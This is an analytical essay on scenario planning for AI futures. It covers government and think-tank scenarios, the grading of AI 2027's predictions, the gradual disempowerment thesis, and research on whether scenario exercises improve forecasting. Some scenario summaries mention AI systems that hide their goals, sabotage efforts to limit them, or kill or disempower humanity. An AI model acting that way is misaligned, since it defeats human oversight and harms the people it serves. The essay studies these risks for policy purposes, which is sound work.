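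In the scenario, most of the profits from AI go abroad, while income tax revenue falls and welfare costs rise. The British state therefore becomes poorer, as in Kasirzadeh's 2040, whereas the invented country ends up with a government that lives comfortably on AI profits and neglects its citizens.

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises: working backwards from a preferred future (backcasting), testing a plan against unexpected shocks, and stress-testing it against all five scenarios. In a stress test, officials ask where the plan fails, who would gain or lose, and which changes would help in more than one scenario. They also separate what they can do themselves from what depends on others. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference those policies make.

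Suppose the invented country's welfare ministry tests its rule on human backup staff against these scenarios:

- In Slow Burn, officials still do much of the work themselves, so the rule costs little and changes little.
- In Open Frontier, cyberattacks are frequent, and the staff keep benefits flowing when the computers fail.
- In Augmented Growth, people stay involved but their skills fade, which strengthens the case for the practice week from the pre-mortem.
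- In Transformation Economy, the rule matters a great deal, but the government is short of money to pay for it.
- In Take-Off, officials approve recommendations they can hardly understand, so practice isn't enough.

The ministry could add the practice week and set aside money for the staff while tax revenue is still high. It would need a different safeguard for Take-Off.

### Why slow change gets little space

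The best-documented reason is how researchers choose factors. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 and kept those that were neither too far upstream nor too far downstream in the chain of causes. It dropped job loss as downstream, because unemployment depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It dropped public backlash as upstream, because it would act through other factors, such as the chance of an international treaty. The nine it kept concern AI's abilities and safety, who leads in developing it, and relations between states.

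This rule would have removed both work and opposition from the invented country. The aim was sensible, since independent factors add more variety. But a factor in a feedback loop, such as job loss in the backlash loop, is both a cause and an effect. Dropping job loss and backlash as separate factors makes the loop easy to miss.

Protests occur in the Centre for Future Generations' stories, and the Centre warns readers that many people underestimate resistance to AI. But its researchers did not use resistance as a factor in deciding which stories to write.

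Scenario writers' tendency to focus on crises is also well documented. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It omitted this outcome because misuse mattered more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, "not because it is unlikely". It also chose not to explore day-to-day disruption at length.

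Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because they thought these were harder for governments to handle and more often neglected. They combined five paths for AI's capabilities with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which made 30 combinations. Three of the five scenarios they chose involve superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at most or all cognitive tasks) by 2030. Two of those three assume that people can control it, an outcome Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider highly unlikely but included because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. That is a good reason to examine it, but it makes the number of scenarios with a given outcome a poor guide to how likely that outcome is.

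Short horizons probably contribute too, though the evidence is thinner. In the British report's Transformation Economy scenario, the story set in 2030 describes only a gradual erosion of influence, while the statement that people will likely become "increasingly disempowered" appears in the outlook to 2040. The Government Office for Science keeps its 2040 outlooks brief because outcomes that far ahead are much more uncertain. The RAND workshop showed that longer horizons are possible by setting its two futures in 2045. A short horizon can still include some slow changes. In Slow Burn, many young people already depend on AI companions for friendship and therapy by 2030.

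It is less clear whether departmental remits matter. Thirteen government bodies contributed to the British workshops, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence. The ministry in charge of election policy is not on the list, but that is at most circumstantial evidence. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it examined their effects on areas such as patients' experience, the workforce and equity, with no separate heading for whether patients and staff could still overrule an AI system. However, Cass-Beggs and da Mota discussed gradual disempowerment under a national security remit, because they defined national security broadly enough to include the economy and public institutions.

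Officials may avoid futures that a minister would find unacceptable, but there is no direct evidence for this. The Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. But it also published Take-Off, in which an AI system hides its goals, sabotages attempts to limit it and might threaten humanity's existence. A scenario in which the government stops serving its citizens might be harder to publish. The rule against including new British policies makes such a scenario difficult to write, but its stated purpose is to keep the scenarios useful for testing policies.

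The same rule removes an important source of balancing feedback. In Transformation Economy, large protests break out against AI, populist parties campaign against it, and AI becomes the decisive political issue, but the British government never responds. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led governments to intervene, but treats intervention as out of scope. A department that wants to study gradual disempowerment would have to add the political response.

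### Where slow change is more prominent

Some reports give slow social change a larger role. The World Economic Forum uses talent as one of its two axes, and education and retraining take years to change a workforce. But its report is about jobs and what they mean for strategy and investment, and even a well-trained workforce can lose influence if employers need fewer people.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota give the fullest account of the mechanism in a scenario called "Precarious Precipice". In it, AI can do many tasks by 2030 but still lacks some human abilities, and it mostly does what its users want. A country that adopts too little AI falls behind in wealth and defence, while one that adopts too much becomes vulnerable to failures in its AI systems, and its people matter less in economic and political decisions. Rivals face the same choice, so a country may be unable to keep to a sensible level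 on its own.

They recommend that governments identify areas where adoption may need limits, or levels of automation beyond which it may need them, and coordinate those limits internationally if necessary. This responds to the argument that competition would defeat public opposition. Governments would still have to agree on a threshold and check that their rivals observe it.

In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario "Big AI", people come to rely on AI for planning, writing and companionship, and public scepticism fades. Society splits between those who see progress and those who see a loss of agency. In one ending, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. That ending would fit the invented country's end state, which includes rule by a few owners of AI companies.

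These scenarios describe people losing influence but don't vary that influence independently of other factors. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy come closest to a useful comparison, because AI is equally capable in both. But they also differ in job losses, international cooperation and the number of leading developers, so a reader can't tell which difference protects people's influence. A better pair for this purpose would have the same AI and the same job losses, but citizens would have strong leverage in one scenario and weak leverage in the other. The hopeful and disempowered versions of 2045 in the invented country would be such a pair. Officials comparing them would have to explain what gave citizens their leverage.

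### What governments have done with the scenarios

The Government Office for Science says that the 2023 scenarios are in regular demand and that departments across the British government have used them to stress-test policies. It does not name a policy, budget or law that changed as a result.

Its most detailed example is the health department's adaptation. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health and care system would use and govern it. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and interviewed people including clinicians, regulators and academics. Researchers coded the interviews by theme and used the results to improve the scenarios. The account ends before any decision. Because the department dropped both scenarios in which AI progress slows, it also could not use them to test whether its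 plans depended on rapid progress.

Use in other reports is easier to trace. According to a summary on the web page for the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper by Hobbs and colleagues contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of evidence on AI's risks. The safety report's writing team had given Hobbs and colleagues comments and advice. The Centre for Future Generations cites the first British scenarios to support its choice of morphological analysis.

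Many people worked on more than one of these reports. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios and is one of the outside experts thanked in the British report. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who co-wrote the Canadian report, used to lead strategic foresight at the OECD and commented on drafts of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. The fastest scenarios in the British and OECD reports share a sentence about robots handling complex tasks "in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". Agreement among these reports is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

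The scenarios may have had more influence than public documents show. Governments keep much of their policy advice confidential, and an official who changes a plan after a workshop may never mention the workshop in writing. Departments could show this influence by recording their plan before a stress test and each change they make afterwards. If the invented country's welfare ministry added the practice week because of Augmented Growth, its file would show that the scenario had changed the rule.

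## What makes a scenario good if it may never be tested

A ministry's file can show that a scenario changed its plans, but not that the scenario was good, and later events may never show that either. A scenario offered as one possibility among several isn't proved wrong when something else happens. If it describes a slow process, its writer can also always say that the process needs more time. For example, if citizens of the invented country still have strong leverage in 2045, the writer of the disempowered scenario can move the date to 2060.

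Scenario researchers therefore use other criteria. Wiek and colleagues argue that these must differ from the criteria for knowledge about past events and can depend on what a scenario is for. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) say that research on how to judge scenario quality is sparse. They developed a method for rating crisis management scenarios and checked whether different raters agreed. Two studies of techniques for intelligence and security analysts, *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* and Önkal and Dhami's *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, use the same five criteria: completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency. In *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, Crawford and Wright (2022) evaluated 213 scenarios from the first wave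 of the pandemic, looking at both their content and how people had developed them.

### Six criteria, and bad scenarios that meet them

The most common criterion is internal consistency, which analysts can check by comparing factors in pairs or with a cross-impact balance. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, calls consistency a safeguard against arbitrariness and a substitute for testing a scenario against facts. Even prominent scenarios can fall short. Two researchers reconstructed the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, and found that some were much more consistent than others and that several fully consistent scenarios were missing from the set. But a government would learn nothing from some consistent scenarios, such as one in which AI suppliers are always honest, officials are always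 alert and citizens are always content.

Traceability means that readers can follow a result back to the assumptions and decisions behind it. Kosow explains that this lets people who didn't help write a scenario decide whether to use it, and that it requires writers to disclose their guesses, errors and detours. One way to check traceability is to give an outsider the documentation and ask them to find the origin of every assumption. Publishing a computer model isn't enough, because even public models can contain hundreds of undocumented assumptions.

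An assumption can be easy to trace and still be poor. Jedlička discusses a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach the technological singularity. Ishizaki and Sugiyama state openly that the model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička considers this assumption highly unlikely to hold in the real world, where AI develops inside a society that reacts to it.

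A good scenario should also explain what causes each step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines scenario building as laying out the causal steps that link a hazard, the source of a risk, to a harm. It found that published scenarios of AI risks usually leave out part of this chain. An analyst can test each link by removing a step and asking whether the next one would happen anyway. This test finds missing causes but not implausible ones. It would not rule out a scenario in which AI assistants correct everyone's grammar, people become too ashamed to speak in public, they stop attending union meetings, and strikes end. Every step has a cause, but the causes are too implausible to justify planning for this scenario.

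A set of scenarios should cover the main uncertainties. Analysts can check this by listing the factors and marking which of their states appear in the set. A government would learn little about disempowerment from four scenarios in which AI does 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the work if citizens keep strong leverage in all four. Covering more futures makes a set safer for planning but harder to prove wrong. A set that includes every outcome from paradise to extinction is too wide, because it would pass the check easily but no event could ever count against it.

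Scenario writers also hope to challenge their readers' beliefs. To test this, readers can list the assumptions in their current plan and mark those the scenario contradicts. The scenario also has to be credible, because it is easy to surprise readers with an implausible story. One in which AI abolishes money overnight would contradict nearly all of their assumptions.

The last criterion is usefulness for a decision. An official can ask whether she would choose a different policy if she took the scenario seriously. Touzet and colleagues set a higher standard. They think scenarios can't support real trade-offs without estimates of likelihood and severity. Many scenario planners would disagree, since they avoid probabilities on principle. A scenario can meet either standard and still lead to the wrong decision. For example, a software company might describe a country that collapses because its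 ministries did not buy the company's monitoring system. The scenario implies a clear action and could even include numerical estimates.

### Tests for slow risks

The six criteria mostly concern how well a scenario is made. Further tests can check a scenario about slow-moving risks against evidence, or at least against the judgment of people who did not write it.

Writers can attach dates to some of the intermediate steps. Suppose an analyst gives the disempowered scenario for the invented country a 20 percent chance. She puts the probability that ministries will dismiss their last backup staff by 2031 at 80 percent if the scenario is right and 20 percent if it is wrong. If the staff are still there in 2031, she should lower her estimate to about 6 percent, because the scenario accounts for 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2) of the 0.68 probability that they stay. If she had predicted only that the staff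 would go "eventually", their presence in 2031 would have given her almost no reason to change her estimate. She can allow for delays, but she has to set the maximum delay before 2031 arrives.

Writers should also say in advance what would count against their scenario. The best observations test the links between its steps. For instance, suppose AI did more than half of the work for ten years, while citizens still won as many appeals and officials still caught as many planted errors as in 2026. The claim that people lose leverage as AI takes over work would then look doubtful. This evidence would be available long before anyone could judge the end state.

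A scenario of decline should include at least one balancing mechanism and specify how strong it would need to be to stop the decline. In the cross-impact matrix, organised opposition prevented disempowerment when its effect on leverage was 3 but not when it was 2. The numbers were invented, but historians and political scientists can dispute a claim about such a threshold.

A second team could try to reconstruct the scenario from the same evidence and starting assumptions, without seeing the ending. If they reach a different ending, the first team probably relied on something it did not write down. Kosow doubts that reproducibility, a standard borrowed from laboratory science, entirely suits scenarios. Two competent teams may reasonably disagree, and they may also agree because they share a mistake, which is likely if they know each other and read the same papers.

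Finally, writers can test their reasoning on earlier technologies. If the argument that AI will make people lose their influence would also apply to the tractor, the writer has to explain what is different now. A good explanation identifies a measurable difference, such as the share of tasks that machines can do.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, is an unusually testable scenario. It describes AI development almost month by month. AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and speed up their own improvement, reaching superintelligence within about a year. A committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending it chooses not to, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a short slowdown is enough to make the leading systems safe.

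The team did not expect all of this to happen. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They tried to choose the most likely answer on major points such as timing and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, he recalled giving their specific guess about the AI systems' goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Always choosing the likeliest event would also have made the story misleadingly calm. It would leave out an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance each month, even though the chance of at least one in three years is about 67 percent.

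The scenario is only partly traceable. It came with numerical forecasts and explanations, but Lifland said that the team used the timeline forecasts mainly to explain its reasoning and did not derive the story directly from them. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date had moved somewhat later, but rewriting the story to match would have taken a lot of work.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario on each numerical prediction. For example, if a figure was predicted to rise by ten points in six months but took a year, its pace would be 0.5. They grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories in several ways, which gave results from 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace. Their headline figure was roughly 65 percent.

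Individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The top American company led its rivals by at most about two months, compared with three to nine months in the story.

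If the world kept moving at 65 percent of the forecast pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because the team expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. The team could revise its forecast this way only because the scenario made dated claims.

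### What self-grading cannot show

Graders make choices that affect the grade. If Lifland and Kokotajlo had averaged the predictions individually, the mean would have been 75 percent and the median 84. They averaged by category instead because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative about the pace of AI progress. Their reason is good, and the choice lowered their grade, but they made it after the results were in.

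A reader could also call the same data a success or a clear miss, depending on which version of the forecast they compare it with. METR measures how long a coding task AI systems can complete. By this measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the team's 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

The team's measure of how much AI speeds up AI research shows another problem. A team member explained in a reply on the AI Futures Project blog that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high because a METR study of AI's effect on programmers had not yet come out. Their estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently a team member, attributed the low grade for this item mostly to that revision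 rather than to slow growth, and said it was unclear how best to handle the revision in the calculation. Rules fixed in 2025 would have settled that question.

The verdicts on the story's descriptions of the world are looser still. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that most descriptions were on pace, using judgements such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate". They admitted that some passages were easy predictions because they described things already true in 2025. They were also unsure whether one extreme chatbot incident contradicted the story, because users had partly provoked it. Independent graders might have reached the same conclusions, but readers would have had more reason to trust their verdicts.

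Measuring a pace also assumes that the world is following the same path more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo's method includes a check for whether events are taking a different path, but the post gives no rule for deciding when they have. Without one, a forecaster can treat almost any shortfall as a delay and record it as a lower multiplier. Lifland and Kokotajlo did publish every numerical prediction and its result, so others can apply a stricter rule.

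### Why good capability forecasts do not confirm the social story

The February grades cover 2025, when little of the social part of *AI 2027* was due to happen. China's theft of an AI model, the leaked memo about safety problems and the committee's vote come in 2027. The story comes closest to disempowerment later, in the ending without a slowdown, when people may still formally approve decisions but have hardly any power over them. All of these events were due too late to be graded in February.

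Even if capability forecasts prove accurate, that wouldn't confirm a scenario about structural risk. People who disagree about whether voters can restrain AI may still expect the same coding scores, so those scores wouldn't favour either side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Touzet and colleagues likewise treat an AI system's capabilities as a source of risk but insist that capabilities don't measure harm.

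Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows that someone can be right about the technology and wrong about how it affects people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the scenario as remarkably accurate about AI, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not appear. He correctly expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China, but he expected this in mid-2024 and it happened in late 2022. One scenario can't show that social forecasts are generally worse than technical ones.

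Even within technology, a forecasting model's success on one part may be little evidence that another part is right. According to a review quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Another comment objects that nobody can grade a claim that an AI model was "aligned" until something goes wrong. Claims about citizens' influence are similarly hard to grade unless somebody chooses a measure.

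### Grading the gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. In their account, as competition pushes organisations to use AI instead, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Each loss makes the others harder to repair, perhaps permanently.

| Test | Result | Reason, and what could be added |
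|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Passes | The losses support one another |
| Traceable assumptions | Partly | Some steps have no stated support in the short version, such as the state living on AI profits; a list of assumptions would help |
| Causal explanation | Passes | Institutions neglect people whom they no longer need |
| A set that spans the uncertainty | Fails | It describes one path; a second version could have citizens keep their influence |
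| Challenge to beliefs | Passes | It contradicts the view that aligning each AI system would be enough |
| Usefulness for a decision | Partly | It proposes responses; it could follow one through to its effects |
| Dated intermediate claims | Fails | It proposes indicators; these could have thresholds and dates |
| Observations that count against it | Fails | It explains why a stable labour share is weak evidence; it could say what would be strong evidence |
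| Balancing mechanism | Partly | It mentions laws and attitudes that protect human work; it could estimate their strength |
| Reconstruction by a second team | Not shown | Another team could start from the same assumptions |
| Past technologies | Partly | It explains why the tractor was different; it could cover political cases too |

These results involve judgement, and adding them up would be a mistake because the tests aren't equally important. Kulveit and colleagues don't provide a set of scenarios, but this matters little because they were arguing for one danger, not trying to map every future. There is also some doubt about consistency, because companies rich enough to influence the state might resist the taxes that are supposed to fund it, as they do in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

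The most serious failure is that nothing clearly counts against the thesis. Kulveit and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the evidence that labour's share of output has been stable, but they could also say what they would expect once AI had replaced most cognitive work. They might predict, for example, that within ten years of AI taking over half of a country's office work, its citizens will win fewer disputes with ministries. If none of the first five such countries showed this decline, they would have to weaken the thesis.

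Past technologies could help make the thesis more precise. Mass armies once gave governments a strong reason to keep ordinary men on their side. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, partly because modern forces needed fewer and better-trained soldiers, but citizens of both countries kept their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments still needed people's work and taxes. But then they should say whether influence falls in proportion to the need for people, or only once a state can do almost entirely without them. The end of conscription is some evidence against the first version but little evidence for or against the second, which can't be tested without a rough threshold.

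Permanence is harder to test. No observation before the loss can show that people would be unable to recover, and waiting until afterwards to find out defeats the purpose of the warning. Kulveit and colleagues could still make testable claims about recovery on a small scale. Permanent loss would become less plausible if ministries that had automated their work repeatedly hired staff back and regained control after a supplier failed, and more plausible if they tried and could not.

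Sceptics' claims should face the same tests. The claim that people adapted to earlier machines and will adapt to AI has no dates, and its defenders can explain any loss of influence as a temporary adjustment. It is also vaguer about what protects people than Kulveit and colleagues are about the dangers. A sceptic could improve it by naming the institution that will protect citizens' influence and the year by which that protection should be visible.

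## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

People can be misled by a scenario that passes every test of quality, or have a useful argument about a crude one, so anyone planning an exercise needs to know how it affects participants' judgement. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a review of the literature, lists the usual claims that scenario planning helps people learn, make sense of events, overcome biases and find better strategic options. For a government worried about slow AI risks, the main possible benefits are more accurate probability estimates, less overconfidence, a wider search for possibilities and better decisions.

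These benefits need different kinds of evidence:

- *More accurate probabilities*: researchers randomly assign people to the exercise or to something else, ask everyone the same resolvable questions, and score the answers when the outcomes are known.
- *Less overconfidence*: researchers compare how sure people are with how often they are right. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones missed the truth too often.
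- *A wider search*: judges who don't know who did the exercise count the distinct possibilities each group found, and later check whether the extra ones mattered.
- *Better decisions*: researchers need a standard for a good choice that doesn't depend on how the participants feel about it.

Decisions are the hardest to study, because a good decision can turn out badly by chance. A 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) that stronger firms may simply be more likely to use scenarios.

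### Wider ranges and higher confidence

The early experiments seem to contradict each other. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share, and to give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 students read one scenario, two or none, then forecast quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

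The studies differed in design. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because they had thought about the question twice. The students also knew more about their topics, which they had chosen themselves.

Both results could still be right, because the width of a range and confidence in a forecast are different things. A student can forecast a world population of 10 billion, give a range of 8 to 13 billion, and feel sure that the answer is sensible. Kuhn and Sniezek measured the two separately and found that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain people were about the quantity, although every type raised their confidence. The last of the forecasts can't be scored until the mid-2040s, so it will be unclear until then whether that confidence was justified.

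Adding a second scenario can make people's judgement more extreme. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports an experiment in which people who saw a scenario alongside its opposite made more extreme forecasts from it, and were more confident in them, than people who saw it alone. An official who reads a gloomy account of 2045 may therefore draw gloomier conclusions from it if the organisers add a cheerful one for balance.

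Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, report more favourable results from an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as preferring a policy that "saves 90 percent of jobs" to one that "cuts 10 percent". It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues the students rated this quality themselves. People may rate a decision highly just because they enjoyed making it, so the framing result is more convincing.

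### Experts judging real investments

Scenario planning is meant for managers and officials, so experiments on students may be a poor guide to its effects. Phadnis and colleagues instead studied experts at three workshops for American transport agencies, which were choosing investments for the next 30 years. The agencies had invited these experts, who included freight company owners, executives and government planners.

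The experts answered a questionnaire, then read one randomly assigned scenario. They spent the morning discussing it in a group and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. In the afternoon they saw all the scenarios and compared the groups' votes. They repeated the questionnaire after the morning session, at the end of the day, or both.

In the first workshop, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55 percent of 343 judgements, but the number of "highly certain" judgements barely changed, from 158 to 157. In the second workshop, average confidence was 81.1 percent before the exercise and 81.4 percent after it. Using several scenarios did not change these experts' overall confidence.

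Reading a single scenario moved experts' opinions towards it. Of all the judgements that changed in the second workshop, 47 percent became more favourable to the investment and 53 percent became less favourable. When the group had voted the investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of changes were favourable, and when the group had voted it wasteful, 69 percent were unfavourable. Experts who had been completely certain changed their judgements about half as often as the rest, partly because they were already at the top of the scale and couldn't become more certain.

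The third workshop came closest to testing decisions. Twenty-seven experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure, with options ranging from specific projects to a general allocation of money. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent. This shift would be welcome if governments usually commit too early, but holding money in reserve can also delay needed work such as bridge repairs.

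The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from every expert. Some of the changes may therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency in how experts answered the two questionnaires. In the third workshop, the questionnaire also identified the more flexible options, which may have encouraged experts to choose them. The statistical tests treated 351 answers as independent although each expert gave 13 of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Each expert's vote also helped determine whether the group considered an investment useful, so the shift towards the scenario may partly reflect a wish to be consistent or to agree with the group.

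### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises had more worrying effects on probability estimates. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is known mainly for showing that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory. Towards the end, it also reports his tests of whether scenario exercises help such experts. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results on Econlib (2006).

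The experts imagined ways Canada might break up and futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and their average total for Canada was 158 percent. Caplan reports that foxes who specialised in the topic were affected most, while hedgehogs were protected by their habit of dismissing odd possibilities. The investment research site CXO Advisory, in its summary of the book, also identifies totals above 100 percent as the danger of open-mindedness. Caplan's account is second-hand and gives no sample sizes, so it's a poor basis for judging how much foxes and hedgehogs differed.

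The same thing could happen in the invented country. Suppose an official gives a 20 percent chance that citizens will lose their leverage by 2045 and an 80 percent chance that they will keep it. She then spends a day on the three routes from the backcast, which are mutually exclusive. Afterwards she gives drift 20 percent and the other two routes 10 percent each, but leaves the chance of keeping leverage at 80. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least one is wrong, but she can't tell which from the total. If she scales them all down to add up to 100, the chance of losing leverage rises from her original 20 percent to 33. She may have discovered routes she had overlooked, or the stories may only have become more vivid to her.

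Caplan also reports that the exercise reduced accuracy, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This evidence is limited because it covers only two topics. Canada stayed together, but in 1995 Quebec rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. If a few more people had voted yes, the same exercise might have seemed to improve the experts' foresight, though probabilities totalling 158 percent would still have been wrong.

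### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

A better test of accuracy needs many questions, and Tetlock later helped run one. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. In the first year, 2011–12, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training.

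Both courses took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The probability course taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence.

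The participants then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Mellers and colleagues scored the forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Both courses improved accuracy, and the probability course improved it more. The table covers questions that stayed open for at least a month and averages the scores of people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and teams.

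| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training reduced forecasting error by about 9 percent in the first week and made little difference later. Perhaps imagining alternatives helps most before much news has arrived, when a forecaster is most likely to have overlooked something. The pattern could also be due to chance, because the reported tests for each period combined both courses.

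Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years of tournaments. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training. An organisation that only wants better short-term probabilities should probably begin with short training against biases.

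### How the results fit together

Imagining a future in detail makes it easier to believe, as the conjunction fallacy also shows. A single scenario therefore shifts people's expectations towards it, as it did for the transport experts in the morning session. Several scenarios shift expectations in different directions, so someone with a fixed view may give a wider range, as Schoemaker's students did. In a group, average confidence may stay the same because some people become more certain and others less. But if nobody has to weigh the futures against each other, people can judge each one more likely until the probabilities they assign add up to more than 100 percent.

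Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning uses one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. People find stories more convincing than they should, but this may help those who are too sure of one future.

If Schoemaker is right, the benefit depends on how overconfident people already were. A scenario may make a hedgehog more realistic by lowering their confidence that citizens will keep their leverage from 98 to 85 percent, but it may also move a fox from 80 to 50 percent for no good reason. This would explain why scenarios affected Tetlock's foxes most, though this is conjecture. If it is correct, an exercise could help the most dogmatic people in a ministry while making its best forecasters worse.

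### Designing an exercise

Organisers can take some precautions against these effects. Suppose the invented country's welfare ministry holds a workshop on the future of citizens' leverage. The officials write down their probabilities before they start, as in a backcast. But they do so for a complete list of outcomes that can't overlap, so the figures must add up to 100 percent. At the end of the day, they give probabilities for the same list again. An official who raises the probability of one outcome must decide which others have become less likely.

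They should also look at comparable cases before they read any stories, since this was part of the more successful course in the tournament. For example, they could ask how often established democracies have stopped serving their citizens after finding oil. The comparison is imperfect, but it gives them a starting point that doesn't depend on how well a story is written.

Organisers can randomly assign groups to start with different scenarios, as Phadnis and colleagues did. If officials who read about a hopeful 2045 put the chance of disempowerment at 10 percent, and those who read about a disempowered 2045 put it at 40 percent, the scenarios probably account for much of the difference. All the groups should then discuss all the scenarios before anyone recommends a policy. They may still fixate on the most frightening one, as Montgomery and Nelson warn, so it would help to make the scenarios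 equally long and vivid.

The workshop should also include something officials can do about the danger. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* argues that managers under stress may play down a threat and cling to their present strategy. If a scenario exercise shows them that this strategy will fail but offers no acceptable alternative, they may cling to it even more. Officials who spend a day reading about how they become irrelevant might react this way. They would have more reason to take the danger seriously if the workshop also covered the rule on human backup staff and what it would cost.

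An exercise can serve some purposes without probabilities. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 simulation of a smallpox attack on the United States. It revealed that policymakers did not understand biological attacks well, that hospitals lacked spare capacity, and that state and federal authorities disagreed over policy. Participants did not need to know how likely an attack was to discover these problems. The ministry's practice week without AI could similarly reveal that nobody can still log in to the old payment system. Finding such a problem would be a good reason to hold the exercise even if it did not change anyone's forecasts.

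### From months to decades

None of these experiments measured accuracy over the decades in which gradual disempowerment might happen. The transport experts considered the next 30 years and Kuhn and Sniezek's students the next 50, but the researchers recorded their confidence and preferences rather than their accuracy. Mellers and colleagues did measure accuracy, but on questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days.

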